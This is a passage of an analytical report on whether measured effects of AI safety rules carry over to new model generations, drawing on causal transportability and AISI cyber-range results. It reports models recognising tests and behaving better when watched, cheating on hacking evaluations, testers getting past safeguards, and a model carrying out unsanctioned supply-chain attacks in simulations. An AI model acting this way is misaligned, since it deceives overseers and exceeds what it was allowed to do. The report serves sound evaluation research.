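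Data alone can't show that the strata are the right ones. In a variant of Pearl and Bareinboim's example, the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages, and the average skill differs between the cities. The same data fit two explanations. New Yorkers may be older, in which case the Los Angeles result may need adjusting. Or both cities may have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers may learn earlier, in which case the result needs no adjustment because language skill doesn't affect how the treatment works.

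An evaluator of AI could make a similar mistake by calling a task hard whenever the model usually fails at it. A task that was hard for a model in 2025 may be easy for its successor, so the label would cover different tasks for each model. The time a human expert needs is a better measure of difficulty because it doesn't change when a new model comes out.

Pearl and Bareinboim make these assumptions visible by drawing a diagram of what causes what and adding a square wherever the two populations might differ. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) gives a method for deciding from any such diagram whether a result carries over. But someone has to know enough to draw the diagram, and if every part of it needs a square, nothing carries over. According to Pearl and Bareinboim, researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions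 in private". An evaluator of an AI law could do better by publishing what they assume has stayed the same, such as the software that filters dangerous requests.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are made up. Suppose a rule cuts the share of harmful responses by 10 percentage points on simple tasks and by 2 points on hard ones. When the evaluator measures the effect, 80% of use is simple and 20% is hard:

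0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points

People give the next generation of models harder work, so that 30% of use is simple and 70% is hard:

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points

The rule works as well on each kind of task as before, but its overall effect has almost halved. The estimate is also less precise. If the figure for hard tasks could be off by 3 points because the first study included few of them, the total could be off by 0.6 points with the old mix of tasks and 2.1 points with the new one.

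Suppose instead that 20% of use is simple tasks, 40% is hard tasks, and 40% is tasks that no earlier model could do, such as running a project unattended for a week. The simple and hard tasks contribute 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.8 points to the effect. The effect on the new tasks is unknown, but if it lies between −10 and 10 points, it adds between −4 and 4 points, and the total lies between −1.2 and 6.8. The effect on the new tasks could be negative if, for example, the rule led developers to move staff from new risks to the ones it names.

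Although this range is wide, the total is positive unless the rule worsens results on the new tasks by more than 7 points (2.8 / 0.4). A legislator who finds that implausible can conclude that the rule still helps. The evaluator should not drop the new tasks and rescale the rest, which would give about 4.7 points (2.8 / 0.6), because that assumes the rule's average effect is the same on the new tasks as on the old ones.

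The formula also fails if the rule changes the mix of tasks. Suppose that without the rule, 15% of responses to simple tasks and 20% of responses to hard ones are harmful, compared with 5% and 18% under the rule. The effects are still 10 and 2 points. Without the rule, 30% of use would be simple, and 18.5% of all responses would be harmful. Under the rule, developers block some hard tasks, the simple share rises to 60%, and 10.2% of responses are harmful. The true effect is 8.3 points, but the formula gives 4.4 with the first mix and 6.8 with the second. The evaluator has to use separate task shares with and without the rule, and can only estimate the shares without it. Capability tiers have the same weakness when used as strata, because a law can influence which tier a developer says its model has reached.

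### Successive models on the same tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has given many of the same hacking tests to successive models. These tests measure what models can do, so they can't show the effect of a law. But they do show how quickly new models gain abilities that no earlier model had.

AISI's more demanding tests use *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI usually gives each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the small units of text that models read and write). Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this range in April 2026.

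Another range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version under the same name later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator who recorded only the model's name would have treated these two results as repeated measurements of the same model.

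The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended security practices, and unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

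The test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. So the result does not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-defended company. The 12 successes in 12 runs also do not prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time.

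The table compares earlier and later models on six tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the scores on AISI's expert tasks. The last three rows come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI expert tasks | GPT-5.4: 52.4% | GPT-5.5: 71.4% |
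| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version: not completed | Mythos Preview, newer version: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol: never | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 |
| Irregular, evading detection | GPT-5.6 Sol: 51% | GPT-6 Astra: 52% |
| Irregular, simulated network attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 94% | GPT-6 Astra: 100% |
| Irregular, finding and exploiting flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol: 85% | GPT-6 Astra: 100% |

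The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is 1 point on one test and the maximum possible on another. Within Irregular's three kinds of task, the average gap depends on how each kind is weighted. It is about 7 points if they count equally, but about 3 points if evasion makes up 80% and the others 10% each. The label "hardened" can also mislead, because it evidently covers more than one level of difficulty. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, but the model always got into AISI's hardened network.

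Zero Energy also shows that testing an earlier model in a stratum isn't enough. Suppose a rule had required stronger safeguards against hacking, and an evaluator had run GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy with and without them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even without safeguards, so the measured effect would have been zero. GPT-6 Astra succeeds every time without safeguards, so the same safeguards could prevent anywhere from none to all of its break-ins. The zero would be correct for GPT-5.6 Sol but useless for predicting the effect on GPT-6 Astra. A stratum should therefore count as observed only if the earlier models were capable of the harm in question.

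Estimates from retired models may sometimes apply better to another company's new models than to the retired models' own successors. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights are public, performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, so evaluators had already tested models with similar abilities. But people who download a model's weights can often remove its safeguards, so an effect that depends on safeguards would probably not carry over to these two models, even where the abilities match.

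Keeping a test the same for every model also has a drawback. On its shorter hacking tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results are comparable over time. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do, and on its cyber ranges it finds that recent models gain disproportionately from a larger allowance. The fixed limit therefore probably makes the gap between generations look smaller than it is.

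### Safeguards and recognition of tests

Hacking ability has risen across most of these generations, but safeguards show no such steady trend. AISI's testers found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards in about six hours, according to Digital Today. In OpenAI's own tests, people use known tricks to get help with prohibited hacking. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

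Those results are hard to combine. OpenAI's percentage covers tricks the company already knew, while AISI's testers were free to invent new ones, and an attacker needs only one that works. In the formula's terms, OpenAI has observed the strata for known tricks, but nobody has observed those for future tricks. Attackers also improve while a model stays the same. In February 2026, AISI described an automated way of defeating even the best-defended systems. A study that sorted requests only by task would miss attackers' improvement, which could greatly reduce a safeguard's effect.

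Improvement in one kind of safety is not evidence of improvement in another. GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier OpenAI models at refusing users' requests for help with hacking, but AISI reported in September that in simulations it carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than they did.

Newer models are also more likely to notice that they are being tested, as the second *International AI Safety Report* warned. When AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sealed test environment, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. This test of a single agent does not establish a trend. In July 2026, AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so some scores may reflect a model's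 skill at exploiting the test.

Test recognition can distort a comparison in either direction. Suppose models give harmful responses 2% of the time when they recognize a test and 8% of the time otherwise, including in real use. An older model that recognizes 10% of tests will score 7.4%, and a newer one that recognizes 60% will score 4.4%. The newer model appears to have improved by 3 points, although it behaves no better in real use.

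Suppose that a law halves the 8% to 4% but leaves the 2% unchanged. The effect in real use is 4 points for both models. Tests would measure 3.6 points for the older model but only 1.6 for the newer one, because the newer model behaves well in most of the tests with or without the law. An evaluator might conclude that the law was becoming less effective.

One way to partly correct for test recognition is to separately analyze runs in which a model's written reasoning mentions a test and runs in which it doesn't, though this misses cases where a model recognizes a test without writing that it has.

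### Repeated practices and single fixes

If a law leads a developer to retrain one model so that a particular trick no longer works, the reduction in harm may end when the developer retires that model. The benefit can recur with each generation if the law instead leads the developer to search every new model for such tricks before release. These two effects might look identical in a study of one generation.

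OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra describes regression testing, in which the company tries tricks from earlier testing periods on the new model to make sure they still fail. The fix to the old model disappears with its weights, but OpenAI keeps the test and can repair the new model if it fails the test. OpenAI also has an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. An effect that works through either procedure is more likely to hold for later models than one that depends on a particular set of weights.

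A fix can also outlast a model if the developer trains the successor on the same corrected data or places the same filter in front of both models. But the filter's failures also carry over, so results from two models behind it aren't independent evidence that it works.

A practice can also continue while its benefit shrinks, so evidence that developers still follow it does not show that its effect has persisted. Suppose a law makes a developer spend ten days testing each model before release. The first model has 20 serious flaws, and the testers find 10, which the developer removes. The next model has 40 that are harder to detect, and the testers find only 4, which the developer also removes.

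A developer's test logs could help to separate these possibilities, which an evaluator could not tell apart from the released models alone. If each new model starts with about as many flaws as the last one did, and testing removes most of them, the benefit depends on testing every model and would probably end if the developer stopped. If each new model starts with fewer flaws, some of the improvement now comes from training or shared software.

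### Testing the principle while the software changes

Researchers who study health apps have a similar problem with changing products. *Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2015) points out that a randomized trial normally requires researchers to freeze the app, so the tested version may be obsolete by the time they publish. They may also find defects during the trial that they aren't allowed to repair. If they repair a defect anyway, nobody can be sure what the trial tested, and leaving the repair out of their report would mislead readers.

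Mohr and colleagues propose that researchers test the principle behind an app and allow software changes that do not alter that principle. Before the trial, the researchers write a *principle statement*, which names the aim, the strategies for achieving it and any technical features being tested. For the diet and exercise app MyFitnessPal, Mohr and colleagues suggest that the principle might have been to promote weight loss and physical activity through goal setting, self-monitoring and feedback.

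Under that statement, the developers could add a barcode scanner during the trial, because it only makes recording food easier. They probably could not add social networking, because encouragement from friends is a different strategy and might explain any weight loss. Researchers should also compare each proposed version with the original, since a series of harmless changes can add up to a different treatment.

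The statement has to be specific enough to test but not so specific that the product can't change. For an AI law, it might read: "Outsiders test each frontier model for at least ten working days before release and report to someone who can delay the release, to reduce serious safeguard failures in the first 90 days of use." Developers could then change the model, the tests and the testers, but they could not cut the ten days to two or send the report to somebody with no power over the release. A new system for monitoring customers' use would be like the social network, because it could reduce failures in a different way.

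In the analysis, Mohr and colleagues treat each version of an app as a possible *moderator*, something that makes an effect stronger or weaker. An evaluator of AI would likewise estimate the effect of outside testing separately for each generation of models and compare the results. Similar effects across several generations would give some reason to expect a similar effect in the next.

According to Mohr and colleagues, the strongest test of a principle is to withhold it from some people and compare the outcomes. A government can hardly exempt a random half of frontier developers from a law, and withholding a basic safeguard could be dangerous. But a developer could add an extra layer of monitoring to a random half of its customer accounts and repeat the experiment for each new model. This would provide thousands of accounts to study per generation instead of one company, but it would estimate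 the effect of one safeguard, not of a whole law, and it couldn't reveal failures that affect the whole company at once.

The proposal needs adapting for frontier AI. Mohr and colleagues call their framework initial and expect most changes to an app to be minor and infrequent, whereas a new AI model may differ from the last in almost every respect. It also takes judgment to decide whether a change leaves the principle intact, and a developer that wants credit for a practice will tend to decide that it does. An outside panel could decide instead, before anyone sees the results.

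### Predicting the next generation

Evaluators can check whether old results are still useful by using them to predict the next generation's results and recording the error. They should publish the prediction, the strata and the test conditions in advance, because otherwise they could adjust them afterwards to make the old estimate look better.

AISI's work shows what such a record might reveal. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of task the leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. It also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. Seven months of growth from there would give about 29 minutes at the slower rate and 45 minutes at the faster one.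 But in AISI's next results, Mythos Preview reliably completed all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

The calculation is rough, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it came out, and AISI did not offer its curves as forecasts. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. Leaving out any single model had still given a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate had not depended on one unusual model. A trend can therefore look stable in past data and still fail at the next release. Constantin reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

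For a regime effect, the evaluator can split the error into parts. In the earlier invented example, suppose the evaluator predicted an effect of 4.4 points, expecting 30% simple tasks and 70% hard ones. When the new model arrives, 20% of its use is simple, 40% is hard and 40% is new. The effects turn out to be 9 points on simple tasks, 1 on hard ones and 3 on new ones, for a total of 3.4. The prediction was 1 point too high, for these reasons:

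| Source of the difference | Points |
|---|---|
| Smaller shares of simple and hard tasks | −1.6 |
| Weaker effects on simple and hard tasks | −0.6 |
| Effect on the new kind of task | +1.2 |
| Total | −1.0 |

The total error is modest only because larger errors partly cancelled out. The evaluator can correct the shares next time with better data on what customers do. The weaker effects on familiar tasks are more worrying, because they mean something other than the kind of task has changed how well the rule works.

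To check whether an effect still holds, the evaluator needs to measure it on the new model with and without whatever the rule requires. That is possible for a safeguard the developer can switch off in a test, but not for a law as a whole. For a law, the evaluator could instead use the old data to predict an outcome, such as the share of harmful requests the next model will refuse, and then compare the prediction with the result. A large error would suggest that the old data no longer describe the new models. A small error would be weaker evidence that they still do, because the law's effect could have shrunk while the developer's own research raised the refusal rate by a similar amount.

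A few predictions give only limited reassurance. If the errors come in random order, the chance that the next error will be larger than all the previous ones is 1 / (k + 1), where k is the number of predictions so far. That chance is 20% after four generations and falls to 5% only after nineteen. A developer with monthly releases would reach nineteen in under two years, but releases so close together would resemble each other and provide less evidence. If every new model exceeds the prediction, as happened with AISI's trends, the errors are not in random order and the next one may be the largest yet.

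The evaluator can then report the transported effect with the largest error to date as a rough margin. If the effect is 4.4 points and the largest error is 1 point, the effect probably still holds for the next generation, at least in direction. If the largest error is 5 points, the evaluator can't tell whether the rule will help the next generation and should measure the effect again.
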